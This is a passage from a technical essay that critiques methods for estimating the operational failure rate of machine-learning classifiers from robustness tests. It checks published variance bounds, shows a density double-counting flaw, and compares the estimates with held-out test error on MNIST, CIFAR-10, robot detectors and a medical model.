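V[λ] = Σ (E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[Opᵢ] V[λᵢ]).

The first term in the brackets comes from uncertainty about the profile, the second from uncertainty about the error rate, and the third from both together. Dong and colleagues then treat λ as approximately normal, which gives an upper bound with 97.5% confidence:

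upper bound = E[λ] + 1.96 × √V[λ].

In the four-cell example, suppose each Opᵢ has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the assessor draws 1,000 random inputs from each cell. The variance of λ is then 0.000102, its standard deviation is 0.0101, and the upper bound is 0.076. About 98% of the variance comes from not knowing exactly how often inputs fall in cell D. Recording more operational inputs would therefore tighten the bound, but running the model on more samples would barely change it.

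These formulas assume that all the Opᵢ and λᵢ are independent. The Opᵢ clearly are not, because they have to add up to 1, so if one is too low, others must be too high. Neighbouring cells also get their estimates from the same recorded points. In the Siemens example, one bandwidth spans 50 cells, so the estimates in a block of 50 × 50 cells rise and fall largely together. If they were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the block's total probability would be 50 times what the independence formula gives.

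Dong and colleagues say they make the assumption largely to keep the mathematics tractable. They concede that it is hard to justify, but note that other reliability models based on partitions make it too. They suggest that Bayesian estimators with joint prior distributions could relax it.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of language-model agents, avoids the problem for the profile by treating the weights as a single set of probabilities that always add up to 1. It uses an imprecise Dirichlet model, in which the assessor fixes the total weight of prior belief but not how it is divided among the cells. The prior works like a few imaginary inputs that could have fallen in any cell. Suppose cells A to D contain 50, 30, 15 and 5 recorded inputs, and the prior counts as two more. Then λ is 0.055 if both imaginary inputs go to A and 0.075 if both go to D, and the assessor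 reports the whole range. This works well for a handful of broad groups. With 62,500 cells and a few thousand points, most cells would have no recorded inputs, and the range would depend mainly on the worst cell.

Dong and colleagues doubt that any method for machine-learning software can be as rigorous with weaker assumptions, which seems too strong. Counting mistakes on a random sample of labelled operational inputs also requires the sample to represent operation, but it does not require separated classes, a vote by the model, or a uniform distribution within cells. Its drawback is that it needs many labels.

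### Three experiments in two dimensions

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on the Siemens points and on two more artificial datasets in the unit square, DS-1 (sparse) and DS-2 (dense). They used random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on the label.

| | Siemens points | DS-1 (sparse) | DS-2 (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on training data | 0.0005 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |
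| Error on test data | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Estimated r | 0.004013 | 0.004392 | 0.002001 |
| Side of a cell | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Number of cells | 62,500 | 62,500 | 250,000 |
| ACU | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Estimate of λ | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Printed variance of λ | 0.000004 | 0.000014 | 0.000002 |
| 97.5% upper bound | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |
| Seconds per cell | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

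At these speeds, assessing every cell one after another takes about 42 minutes for the Siemens points, 31 minutes for DS-1 and just under three hours for DS-2.

For the Siemens points, λ is 1.64 times the ACU. This ratio is the average probability of the cells where the model errs, weighted by their error rates, divided by the average probability of all cells. Mistakes therefore fall in cells that are 64% more probable than average. Dong and colleagues explain that the mistakes cluster around the border between the classes, which runs near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common. The ratio is only 1.03 for DS-1, whose profile is nearly flat, and 1.11 for DS-2, so in those two experiments the ACU alone would have given almost the same answer.

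The estimated r for the dense dataset is less than half that for the sparse one. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data. We would also expect this difference if the classes touch and the measured gap depends mostly on the number of points, but we can't tell whether that is the case from two datasets with different shapes.

The ACU for the Siemens points is equivalent to 186 cells in which the model is always wrong. The vote in empty cells alone could produce much of this. If the model's dividing line crossed about 750 empty cells and cut off a quarter of each on average, the ACU would be 0.003 wherever the true border lay. A line three times as long as the side of the square would cross enough cells, and random forests often draw jagged borders with isolated patches. A breakdown of the ACU into normal and empty cells would show how much of it depends on human labels.

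All three estimates are below the error on test data, by a factor of 1.5 for DS-2 and almost ten for DS-1. One possible reason is that some empty cells were labelled wrongly. The estimate for the Siemens points may therefore be too low, yet it is already nearly five times the suggested target of 0.001. However, it counts both kinds of mistake, and only labelling red points green is dangerous.

### Checking the published bounds

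The published variances and upper bounds are inconsistent. If the variance for the Siemens points is 0.000004, the standard deviation is 0.002, and the upper bound should be 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002, or about 0.0088. The published bound is 0.004899, which follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation rather than the variance. The other two datasets have the same inconsistency.

| Dataset | Published bound | Bound if the printed figure is a standard deviation | Bound if it is a variance |
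|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.004899 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| DS-1 | 0.008319 | 0.008317 | 0.0156 |
| DS-2 | 0.005252 | 0.005253 | 0.0080 |

Rounding in the printed figures can explain the differences in the last digit.

The column heading is probably wrong and the bounds right, because the method's formula can't produce a variance as large as 0.000004 for the Siemens points. With Gaussian bumps and a bandwidth of 0.2, the density can't exceed 3.98, so a cell of this size has a probability of at most 0.000064 and contributes between 0 and that amount to λ. The variance of a quantity between 0 and c is at most c times its mean. Adding this up over independent cells limits the variance of λ to 0.000064 × 0.004891, or about 0.0000003, which is less than a tenth of the printed figure.

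Under the correct reading, the bounds are very tight. For the Siemens points, the upper bound is only 0.16% above the estimate. It accounts only for chance variation in the recorded points and the random samples. Even if correlations between cells made the standard deviation 50 times larger, the bound would rise only to about 0.0053. Wrong labels could cause a much larger error. If the model were wrong throughout a set of empty cells that together receive 1% of inputs, the true λ would be about 0.015, three times the published bound, but the calculated bound would not change.

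## Applying the method to images and robots

Zhao and colleagues could test every cell of a square, but nobody can do this for images. They, and later Dong and colleagues, therefore tested a selection of small regions and used two different methods to estimate λ from the results.

### Why the number of cells explodes

Splitting each of d measurements into b divisions gives bᵈ cells. The Siemens square, with 250 divisions per side, takes 42 minutes to assess. At the same speed, a cube with 250 divisions per side has 15.6 million cells and would take a week, and a four-dimensional cube has 3.9 billion and would take five years.

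Image classes are further apart, so the cells can be larger, but this hardly helps. For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues use L∞ balls with a radius of 0.1. Each ball is 0.2 wide, so it takes five to span the range of a single colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, so covering the space takes 5³⁰⁷² balls, a number with 2,148 digits.

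Nearly all of these cells would contain only coloured static, so a random sample would be useless because practically every cell in it would have a probability close to zero. Dong and colleagues add that so many cells are hard even to index for sampling.

### Testing only the most probable cells

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed ranking the cells by probability and testing them from the top until the tested cells cover 99% of expected use. If k cells are enough, the estimate is

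λ ≈ Σ Opᵢ λᵢ + (1 − Σ Opᵢ) × λ_rest,

where both sums run over the k tested cells. The assessor sets λ_rest, the error rate in all the other cells, either to the worst case, which is 1, or to the average of the tested cells.

The choice can change the estimate about sixfold. Suppose the tested cells cover 99% of use and contribute 0.002 to λ. Using the worst case for the remaining 1% adds 0.01, which gives 0.012. Using the average adds 0.00002, which gives about 0.002. With a 99% threshold, the worst-case version can never support a claim that λ is below 0.01, however good the model is. The average version assumes that the model does as well on rare inputs as on common ones, which is probably too optimistic because training sets usually contain few rare inputs.

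The saving depends on how concentrated the profile is. If all 62,500 cells of the square were equally likely, reaching 99% would still take 61,875 of them. The method helps when a few cells account for nearly all use, and an assessor needs an accurate profile to find those cells.

### Averaging over balls around recorded images

Dong and colleagues replaced this in 2022 with a method that never divides the space at all. It starts from n recorded images and works as follows:

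1. Compress each image into a short code and fit a density to the codes.
2. Decode each code into a clean image and place a norm ball around it, with a radius smaller than r. Give the ball a weight wᵢ equal to its estimated probability under the fitted density.
3. Draw k of the n balls at random, with replacement.
4. Estimate the local error rate λᵢ in each ball by multilevel splitting.
5. Take the weighted average of the error rates.

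The last step uses the formulas

E[λ] = Σ wᵢ λᵢ / Σ wᵢ

V[λ] = (1 / (k − 1)) × (Σ wᵢ λᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − E[λ]²),

with sums over the k balls. The upper bound with 97.5% confidence is again the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations.

The computing time grows in proportion to k and no longer depends on the number of cells. Each ball took 0.43 seconds for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10 on a machine with an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Processing 70,000 MNIST balls one after another would take 8.4 hours, and 25,000 CIFAR-10 balls would take 47 hours.

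The balls do not cover the space, so the law of total probability, which made the sum over cells exact, no longer applies. Few future images will fall inside any of the balls. A new handwritten 7 is outside a ball of radius 0.3 if even one pixel differs from the recorded digit by more than 0.3, and people draw the edges of a 7 in different places. We can estimate λ from the average only if the error rates around recorded images are typical of those around future ones. This assumption is reasonable for images the model was not trained on, but not for its training images, which it has learned to label correctly.

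Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building the balls from data can introduce bias, and suggest checking the set of balls and rebuilding it if necessary. They also assume that drawing only k balls is the main source of uncertainty, so the variance formula leaves out errors in the individual weights and error rates. They defend this assumption when k is much smaller than n, but their main MNIST result uses k = 70,000, the size of the entire collection. With k that large, the uncertainty from drawing balls should be small, and the neglected errors may well be larger.

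The variance formula has another weakness. It is correct when all the weights are equal, but a few balls with very large weights can dominate the average. Suppose that 1% of the balls have 1,000 times the weight of the others. If the weights are unrelated to the error rates, an average over 70,000 such balls is only about as precise as an equal-weight average over 845. The true standard error is then about nine times the one that the formula gives.

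### What the weighted average converges to

The estimate itself has a more serious problem. The derivation below uses the published equations and assumes, as Dong and colleagues do, that the recorded data follow the operational profile.

Let g(x) be the density from which the recorded images come, w(x) the weight of a ball at x, and λ(x) the local error rate there. As k grows, the average of wᵢλᵢ approaches ∫ g(x) w(x) λ(x) dx, and the average of wᵢ approaches ∫ g(x) w(x) dx. The estimate therefore converges to

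∫ g(x) w(x) λ(x) dx / ∫ g(x) w(x) dx.

The weights are proportional to Op(x). If the data follow the profile, g(x) is also Op(x), and the limit becomes

∫ Op(x)² λ(x) dx / ∫ Op(x)² dx.

The assessor wants to estimate ∫ Op(x) λ(x) dx. The estimator counts the density twice because common inputs have more balls around them and each of those balls also gets a larger weight.

Suppose that the input space consists of two regions of equal volume:

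| | Common region | Rare region |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Error rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Share of balls drawn | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight of each ball, in proportion to density | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Resulting share of the weighted average | 0.988 | 0.012 |

The true λ is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019. The estimator converges to

(0.9² × 0.01 + 0.1² × 0.1) / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.0091 / 0.82 = 0.011,

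which is about 40% too low. More balls will not correct this.

The error in the estimate equals the covariance between density and error rate under the profile, divided by the average density. The estimate is therefore too low if the model does worse on rare inputs and too high if it does worse on common ones. A trained classifier is more likely to do worse on rare inputs, which is the dangerous case because the model then looks more reliable than it is.

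The error can be much larger in spaces with more dimensions. If the codes follow a bell curve in every dimension, squaring the density produces another bell curve with half the variance, so the estimator in effect tests the model on a narrower range of inputs. Suppose the codes have eight numbers, as they do for MNIST, and the model fails only on the 2% of codes furthest from the centre. Then λ is 0.02, but the estimator converges to about 0.000015. A wide bandwidth would reduce the error somewhat, because it makes the weights more even.

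The correct weight is Op(x)/g(x), the density in operation divided by the density of the data. The same ratio corrects a test set with the wrong mix of classes. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang and colleagues, shares an author with the 2022 method and follows the same rule. It weights each example by its density under random changes divided by its density under the adversarial sampler. When the data already follow the profile, the ratio is 1 everywhere and all the balls should have equal weights.

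Weighting by density is right in some cases. If an assessor could draw balls evenly from a set that covers the whole input space, g would be flat, and the published formula would converge to λ. Dong and colleagues describe such a set as the population that their balls represent, which may be how the formula arose. Weighting by density would also work for simulated images spread evenly over the range of possible codes, with weights from separate operational data. The double counting is harmless if the profile is flat or the error rate is unrelated to density. The derivation would not apply to software that draws or weights the balls differently from the published description.

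It also changes how we should read the average cell unastuteness (ACU) that Dong and colleagues report for images. By definition, the ACU counts every cell equally, but they calculate it as an equal-weight average over the same balls. These balls are centred on data points, so dense areas have more of them and count more. If the data follow the profile, the figure they report as the ACU is the better estimate of λ.

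### Results for digits and photographs

Dong and colleagues trained two networks on each image collection, one normally and one on adversarial examples. The last column of the table gives the average size of the smallest change DeepFool found that caused a mistake.

| | Error on training data | Error on test data | Balls | Estimate of λ | Average smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.0051 | 0.0235 | 70,000 | 0.000474 | 0.198 |
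| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0173 | 0.0212 | 70,000 | 0.000177 | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.0190 | 0.0854 | 25,000 | 0.3152 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.0013 | 0.1628 | 25,000 | 0.0968 | 0.337 |

The MNIST estimates are hard to reconcile with the test results. The normal network gets 235 of 10,000 test images wrong, so if the test images represent operation, λ should be near 0.0235, which is fifty times the estimate.

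Using training images as centres explains only part of the gap. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so a set of 70,000 balls presumably includes both. The normal network misclassifies about 306 of the training images, which brings its total to 541 mistakes across both sets, or 0.77%. That is still 16 times the estimate of λ. For the network with adversarial training, the same calculation gives 1.79%, about 100 times the estimate.

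The weights probably account for much of the remaining difference. Dong and colleagues report that the equal-weight average for the normal MNIST network is higher than its test error, which makes it at least about 50 times the weighted estimate. They attribute this to a very uneven profile, which also made the variance fluctuate and the upper bound loose. Given the double counting, the equal-weight figure is more believable. Decoding may also contribute, because an image rebuilt from eight numbers loses some of the odd strokes that make a digit hard to read.

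The weighted and equal-weight averages are much closer for CIFAR-10, from which Dong and colleagues conclude that the CIFAR-10 profile is flatter. Another possible reason is that each code has 16 numbers, so the codes lie further apart. If the bumps of the density estimate barely overlap, the density at each point comes mostly from its own bump, and the weights are nearly equal whatever the true profile is.

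The normal CIFAR-10 network has an estimated λ of 0.3152, nearly four times its error on test data. Much of the increase could come from sensitivity to noise, as Dong and colleagues believe, but some could come from the decoder, because 16 numbers cannot record much of a photograph with 3,072 values. If a decoded image is too blurred to recognise, the network will fail even at the centre of the ball, where there is no noise. Testing the networks on decoded images without added noise would separate the two effects.

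### Two estimates for the same digits

The 2021 paper also assessed an MNIST network with a test error of 0.0235, and Zhao and colleagues estimated its λ at 0.0365 and its ACU at 0.1066. The 2022 estimate of λ is 77 times lower, although the reported error is the same and the network was probably the same or very similar. For CIFAR-10, the estimate of λ rose by a third, from 0.2344 to 0.3152.

The main change was in the procedure. In 2021, the assessors chose the most probable cells, counted each one once, multiplied its error rate by its probability, and added an allowance for the cells they had not tested. In 2022, they drew balls around recorded images and weighted them by density, although choosing recorded images already favours dense areas. They made no allowance for the rest of the space. If the assessors assumed the worst case for an untested 1% in 2021, that allowance alone was 0.01,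 which is 21 times the entire 2022 estimate.

Double counting should lower the estimate for MNIST, whose profile is uneven, and have little effect on the estimate for CIFAR-10. It can't explain why the CIFAR-10 estimate rose, so something else must also have changed, perhaps the choice of regions. Dong and colleagues have published their code, models and data, so someone could repeat the MNIST assessment with equal weights and measure how much of the difference the weighting causes.

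The 2021 and 2022 estimates differ by a factor of 77, far more than any of the confidence intervals in this work would lead one to expect. An engineer with a target of 0.001 would have rejected the network on the 2021 estimate and accepted it on the 2022 estimate.

### An underwater vehicle and a ground vehicle

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two robots that use YOLOv3, a network that finds and labels objects in an image. The first is a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and then docks by itself. They collected training images in a large simulated pool and ran the missions in a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank. The second is Jackal, a physical robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign.

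Engineers usually rate such detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many objects of a given kind the detector finds and how many of its detections are false. The table gives the detectors' average precision on test data.

| Vehicle | Object | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | Pipe | 0.971 | 0.914 |
| Underwater | Floating ball | 0.909 | 0.883 |
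| Underwater | Gas canister | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| Underwater | Gas tank | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| Underwater | Oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Underwater | Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Underwater | **Mean** | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Ground | Stop sign | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| Ground | Parking sign | 0.982 | 0.821 |
| Ground | Cycle sign | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Ground | Crossing sign | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| Ground | One-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |
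| Ground | **Mean** | 0.988 | 0.801 |

For the underwater vehicle, the balls had a radius of 0.06, and the estimates of λ were plotted against the number of balls. Adversarial training lowered both λ and the equal-weight average, even though it lowered the detector's precision. The two averages were similar because the estimated profile was fairly flat, so double counting should matter less here than for MNIST.

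Dong and colleagues removed every image that showed several labelled objects, so that each image had one label. The estimate therefore does not cover a frame with a pipe in front of an oil barrel, which an inspection robot will surely encounter. It also covers only the choice of label, although a detector must find the object and place a box around it too. Dong and colleagues leave these functions to future work.

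The ground vehicle produced the opposite result. Adversarial training cut its mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues conclude from the estimates of λ that such training can harm reliability if it reduces generalisation too much. But precision on the training images fell about as far, from 0.99 to 0.81, which suggests that the network learned less during training rather than generalising worse, perhaps because the altered images were too hard for it.

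The docking cage accounts for about half of the fall in the mean for the underwater vehicle, and the one-way sign accounts for about half for the land vehicle. A mean over classes does not show that so much of the fall comes from a single class, and neither does an overall λ if the class is rare. Every underwater mission ends at the docking cage, so the loss there may matter more than the improvement elsewhere.

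The underwater results come entirely from simulation. Dong and colleagues planned further tests in a real wave tank, with artificial waves and changing light. The work was part of the University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* project, which aimed to demonstrate the method on two real vehicles, a BlueROV and a Saab Seaeye Falcon. Researchers have since used a similar structure for robots controlled by reinforcement learning. They verify stretches of the robot's path under noisy observations and combine the results according to an operational profile.

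### A medical model checked by random sampling

CORONET is a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 and predicts how severe the illness will be. Its model is a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible outputs. Because the model has so few inputs, Dong and colleagues could compare their estimate with plain random sampling, and it agreed with the result from 100,000 samples. They also report that their method finds rare mistakes much more easily when the changes to the inputs are very small.

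This agreement is a useful check on the calculation, since a serious programming error would probably have made the two results differ. It is much weaker evidence that the result is the true λ, because random sampling around the same records, with the same labels and assumptions about noise, would share any mistake in those assumptions. Only a comparison with the outcomes of new patients could test them. A sample of 100,000 is also too small to confirm a very low λ. If λ were 0.00001, the sample would contain one mistake on average.

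The definition of λ contains no radius, so the model has one failure rate under a given operational profile. Yet Dong and colleagues found that the estimate of λ rises with the radius of the balls, which they consider intuitive because larger disturbances cause more uncertainty. The radius is therefore acting as an assumption about how much the inputs vary in use. For CORONET, that variation would be the measurement error in a patient's data, which a hospital could find out. The distance between differently labelled records only shows how large the balls can be before their labels become doubtful.

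### Does adversarial training make a model more reliable?

According to the estimates of λ, adversarial training made the MNIST network 2.7 times and the CIFAR-10 network 3.3 times more reliable. It also nearly doubled the CIFAR-10 network's test error, which supports Dong and colleagues' statement that the training reduced accuracy. On MNIST, however, the test error fell slightly and only the training error rose.

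The CIFAR-10 result depends on how noisy the operational images are. In a ball of radius 0.1, each colour value changes at random by up to 25 of the 255 steps, which is strong noise for a camera in good light. If the operational images look like the test images, the normal network will misclassify 8.5% of them and the adversarially trained network 16.3%, so adversarial training makes the component less reliable.

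The normal network is more reliable when fewer than about a third of the images are noisy, and the adversarially trained network is more reliable when more are. This assumes that the normal network errs on 8.5% of clean images and 31.5% of noisy ones, and that the adversarially trained network errs on 16.3% of both. The 16.3% figure for noisy images is more pessimistic than the adversarially trained network's estimated λ of 9.7%, but that estimate is below the network's error on clean test images, probably because many of the balls surround training images.

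Dong and colleagues call for training methods that give both robustness and generalisation. One candidate that Zhang and colleagues tested in *PRBench* searches for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of misclassified inputs and trains the model on it. This method combined the robustness of adversarial training with the better accuracy and generalisation of methods that train on random noise, but training took longer.

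## When robustness evidence improves on ordinary testing

An assessor who already has labelled images from operation might ask why anyone should test robustness as well. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. The test images are a random sample of the inputs the component will meet, with correct labels.
2. The share of wrong answers on such a sample is an unbiased estimate of λ.
3. If small disturbances such as sensor noise cause failures in operation, they also cause failures in the sample, and in the same proportion.
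4. If a robustness-based estimate differs from the held-out error by more than chance allows, it is either wrong or measuring something other than λ.

Everything here follows from the opening assumption that the data represent the operational profile, which often fails because developers tend to balance their test sets. But Dong and colleagues can't use this to explain a disagreement in their own results, because their method makes the same assumption.

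The usual definitions support the objection. Pai proves that a two-class model's generalisation error equals its failure probability when each mistake counts as 1. Bensalem and colleagues include the operational profile in their definition of generalisation error and equate that error with the probability of failure on demand. Generalisation error then accounts for every failure, so robustness has nothing to add, yet elsewhere in the same paper Bensalem and colleagues describe reliability as a combination of generalisation and robustness.

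Pai argues that when a model fails on disturbed inputs, the underlying fault is an inadequate description of the operating conditions. Aviation engineers already treat a lack of robustness in conventional airborne software as a fault in the requirements. On this view, the remedy is to add abnormal inputs to the profile and test the model on them.

### Two estimates of the same number

The normal MNIST network got 235 of 10,000 test images wrong, or 2.35%, with a 95% interval from 2.05% to 2.65%. Dong and colleagues' method gave a λ of 0.047%, which would mean about five mistakes in 10,000. For the normal CIFAR-10 network, the held-out error was 8.54%, with an interval from 8.0% to 9.1%, and the method gave 31.5%. The method's estimate is far too low for MNIST and far too high for CIFAR-10, so no fixed correction would repair it.

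Dong and colleagues conclude that a model is robust when its average cell unastuteness (ACU) is below the test error, and not robust when it is above. This may be reasonable for the ACU, which ignores how often each cell occurs. But their estimate of λ and the held-out error are meant to estimate the same probability, so if they differ, at most one of them can be right.

There are several possible causes:

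| Possible cause | Effect on the estimate of λ | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Balls centred on training images | Lowers it | Use only held-out images as centres |
| Weights that count density twice | Lowers it if the model does worse on rare inputs | Give all balls equal weight |
| Decoded images in place of real ones | Could raise or lower it | Test the model on decoded images without noise |
| Noise stronger than in operation | Usually raises it | Photograph a fixed scene repeatedly and measure the variation |
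| Wrong labels inside the balls | Could raise or lower it | Ask people to label a sample of altered images |

The first two are the likeliest explanations for MNIST, and decoding and excessive noise for CIFAR-10.

An assessor could narrow this down by placing balls of equal weight around real test images and varying their radius. At radius zero, each ball contains a single image, and the average local error rate equals the held-out error exactly. Any change as the radius grows must come from the added noise. Zhao and colleagues mention a similar procedure, which averages local astuteness over the test set, but call it over-simplified, partly because it assumes that the test set matches the data seen in operation. The full method, as they demonstrated it, makes the same assumption about its data.

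Two papers provide direct evidence against the label assumption. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes altered MNIST digits that stay inside the norm ball around a test image but no longer show the same digit. A network trained to give one answer throughout the ball gets these wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a study in which 40 people judged such images, including 50 made by hand. When people saw a new digit, the networks that best resisted ordinary adversarial examples tended to match their answers less often.

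An assessor who gives the whole ball its centre's label would count those wrong answers as right. This probably has little effect on λ, because random noise would almost never produce such an alteration, but it matters more for claims about the worst case.

### What extra tests around each image add

Supporters of the method reply that ordinary testing needs too many labels. Zhao and colleagues point out that when mistakes are rare, claiming high reliability with confidence takes a very large sample. Labels take human time, whereas computing time keeps getting cheaper. If one label holds for a whole neighbourhood, then 1,000 labelled images, each with 100 noisy copies, provide 100,000 tests. They conclude that an estimate based on more tests is more trustworthy.

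How much the copies add depends on how similar their results are. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two copies of the same image. If there are n images with m copies each, the tests are worth

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests. For 1,000 images with 100 copies each, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,110 |
| 0.5 | 1,980 |
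| 0.1 | 9,174 |
| 0.01 | 50,251 |
| 0 | 100,000 |

With a correlation of 0.9, running 100,000 tests provides only as much evidence as 110 more labelled images. Even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to only 1,111 independent tests.

The correlation depends on why the model fails. Suppose two models both have a λ of 1%. One fails on every version of 1% of images, perhaps because the objects in them have an unusual shape. Testing noisy copies of each image adds no information about this model, and the standard error with 1,000 images stays at 0.31 percentage points. The other model fails on 1% of the noisy versions of every image. Its copies behave like independent tests, so using 100 per image reduces the standard error to 0.03 points. An assessor can measure how much the local error rate varies from image to image to find where a real model lies between these extremes.

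The normal MNIST network may be close to the first extreme. Dong and colleagues published its local error rate for only one image, where it was below 10⁻¹⁸, yet the network gets 2.35% of test images wrong. This would make sense if most local error rates are practically zero and a few are close to 1, though one image is weak evidence.

Local tests also don't remove the limit on what an assessor can conclude from a failure-free sample. Suppose an assessor tests the neighbourhoods of 2,995 operational images and finds that every local error rate is below one in a billion. With 95% confidence, this shows only that at least 99.9% of operational images have local error rates that low. The model could fail on all the others, so the upper bound on λ is still about 0.001, the same as for 2,995 ordinary tests without a failure. A smaller upper bound requires an assumption about untested neighbourhoods.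 The method therefore helps least with very rare failures, although their rarity is one of the main arguments for using it.

### When the test images are cleaner than operation

Local tests are more useful when the test set lacks disturbances that occur in operation. The classifier discussed earlier passes 2,995 tests but mislabels 3% of slightly noisy copies of the same images. If operational images were as noisy as the copies, and the test images were a fair sample of them, the classifier should have failed about 90 of the original tests. It failed none, so its λ must be well below 3% under the conditions of the test. The failures on noisy copies are still a useful warning about what might happen if the camera gets worse.

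The copies are noisier than the originals because a photograph already contains noise from the camera. If the assessor adds independent noise of the same strength, the standard deviation of the noise in the copy is 1.4 times that in the original. An assessor who treats the copies as typical images therefore counts the noise twice. Decoding may avoid this problem because it is meant to produce a clean image before the assessor adds noise, but it also loses some of the photograph's detail.

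Now suppose that developers took all their test photographs with a new camera and measured an error rate of 1%. Records show that 20% of operational images come from worn cameras, and engineers have measured the extra noise these produce. When they add this noise to the test images, the error rate rises to 6%. Then

λ = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%.

The held-out error was half the true figure, and correcting it took no new labels. The correction works only if the labels are still valid after the noise is added, the noise resembles what the cameras produce, and the weights match how often that noise occurs. If worn cameras took only 5% of the images, λ would be 1.25%.

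Zhao sets similar conditions. The assessor needs both the operational profile and a second distribution over the forms each demand can take, such as slightly different photographs of the same sign. The assessor has to justify both distributions, and two inputs that are close together may still represent different demands.

### Product, sum and split

Three proposals relate robustness to generalisation, and one example can be used to compare them. Suppose a model would label 9,700 of 10,000 operational images correctly if the images contained no noise. Noise makes 200 of these answers wrong and corrects none of the others, so the model labels 9,500 images correctly and λ is 5%.

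Zhao and colleagues proposed multiplying generalisability by robustness. An assessor who takes this literally would measure an accuracy of 95% on operational images. If robustness tests correctly show that 9,500 of 9,700 right answers survive the noise, robustness is 97.9%. The product is

0.95 × 0.979 = 0.930,

which implies a failure rate of 7.0% instead of 5%. The 200 failures caused by noise have lowered both factors.

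The product is correct if the first factor is the accuracy on noise-free images, since 0.97 × 0.979 = 0.95. But nobody has noise-free photographs from operation, so the assessor would have to estimate that accuracy some other way. The product makes no sense with worst-case robustness. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 93.8% of test images correctly but got none right under attack, so the product would give it a reliability of zero.

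Zhao, first author of the paper that proposed the product, later warned against this kind of double counting. If the profile and representative sampling already capture a source of variation, a robustness measurement only makes part of the existing assessment explicit, and "it must not be counted again as an independent risk factor".

The weighted sum over cells does not have this problem, because every input belongs to exactly one cell. If the assessor knows each cell's probability and error rate, the sum is exactly 5%. However, the sum doesn't separate robustness from generalisation, so a developer can't tell from it how much of λ is due to noise.

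Pai suggests a split that would show this, as a direction for future work in aviation:

generalisation error = part due to a lack of robustness + remainder.

In the example, this is 5% = 2% + 3%. The total is correct as long as each failure is counted in only one part, so engineers need a rule for sorting failures. Pai suggests measuring the robustness part by how often abnormal inputs lead to failures. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 images are noisy, and that the model would have failed on 60 of these even without the noise. If every failure on a noisy image counts towards robustness, the split becomes 2.6% + 2.4%. Changing the rule moves failures from one part to the other, but λ stays the same. The split is therefore safer than the product for reporting results, but it is not a new way to estimate λ.

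Bensalem and colleagues split the same error into three parts by its origin in development. The first is the gap between the trained network and the best possible network of the same design. The second is the gap between that network and the best possible classifier. The third is the error that no classifier could avoid, for example because people disagree about the labels. None of these parts corresponds to robustness, and an assessor can't measure the first two directly because nobody knows what the best network is.

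### Predictions compared with observed errors

Learning theory has its own way of adding robustness to error. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, divide the input space into areas and prove that, with high probability,

error ≤ training error + Σ (nᵢ/n) sᵢ + an allowance for chance.

Here nᵢ/n is the share of training examples in area i. The local sensitivity sᵢ is the average difference in loss between a training example in the area and a random input from the same area. If each mistake counts as 1, sᵢ is the probability that the model gets one of the two right and the other wrong. An older theorem by Xu and Mannor uses the largest difference in any area instead of the average, so a single mistake in the same area as a right answer adds 100% to the bound and makes it useless. Another proven bound replaces the first two terms with a weighted average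 of the areas' error rates.

They tested these bounds on 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, which they divided into 10,000 areas. The results for one network, ResNet18, were:

| Measure | Without the allowance for chance | With the allowance (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Training error plus local sensitivity | 60.2% | 91.7% |
| Weighted average of local error rates | 31.0% | 62.5% |
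| Observed test error | 30.2% | |

The sum is about twice the observed error because sensitivity ignores whether the network does better or worse on a neighbouring image than on the training image. If the network gets the training image wrong and the neighbour right, the difference raises the sum even though the neighbour is not a failure.

The published figures also show that these areas are too coarse to measure local robustness. They imply a training error of 21.2%, so the sensitivity term is 60.2% − 21.2% = 39.0%. If the network's results on two images from the same area were unrelated, the sensitivity would be about 0.212 × 0.690 + 0.788 × 0.310 = 39.1%, which is almost the same. A failure on one image therefore gives almost no information about the network's results on the others in its area.

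Than and colleagues calculated the weighted average from 50,000 labelled validation images, so it is essentially held-out error with slightly different weights. It is within a percentage point of the observed error for ResNet18, and its correlation with accuracy across the 20 networks is −0.993, but this agreement is not evidence that robustness predicts failures. An assessor who counts mistakes in a sample of 50,000 images and finds an error rate of 30.2% gets an upper bound of 30.7% with 99% confidence, compared with 62.5% from the theorem.

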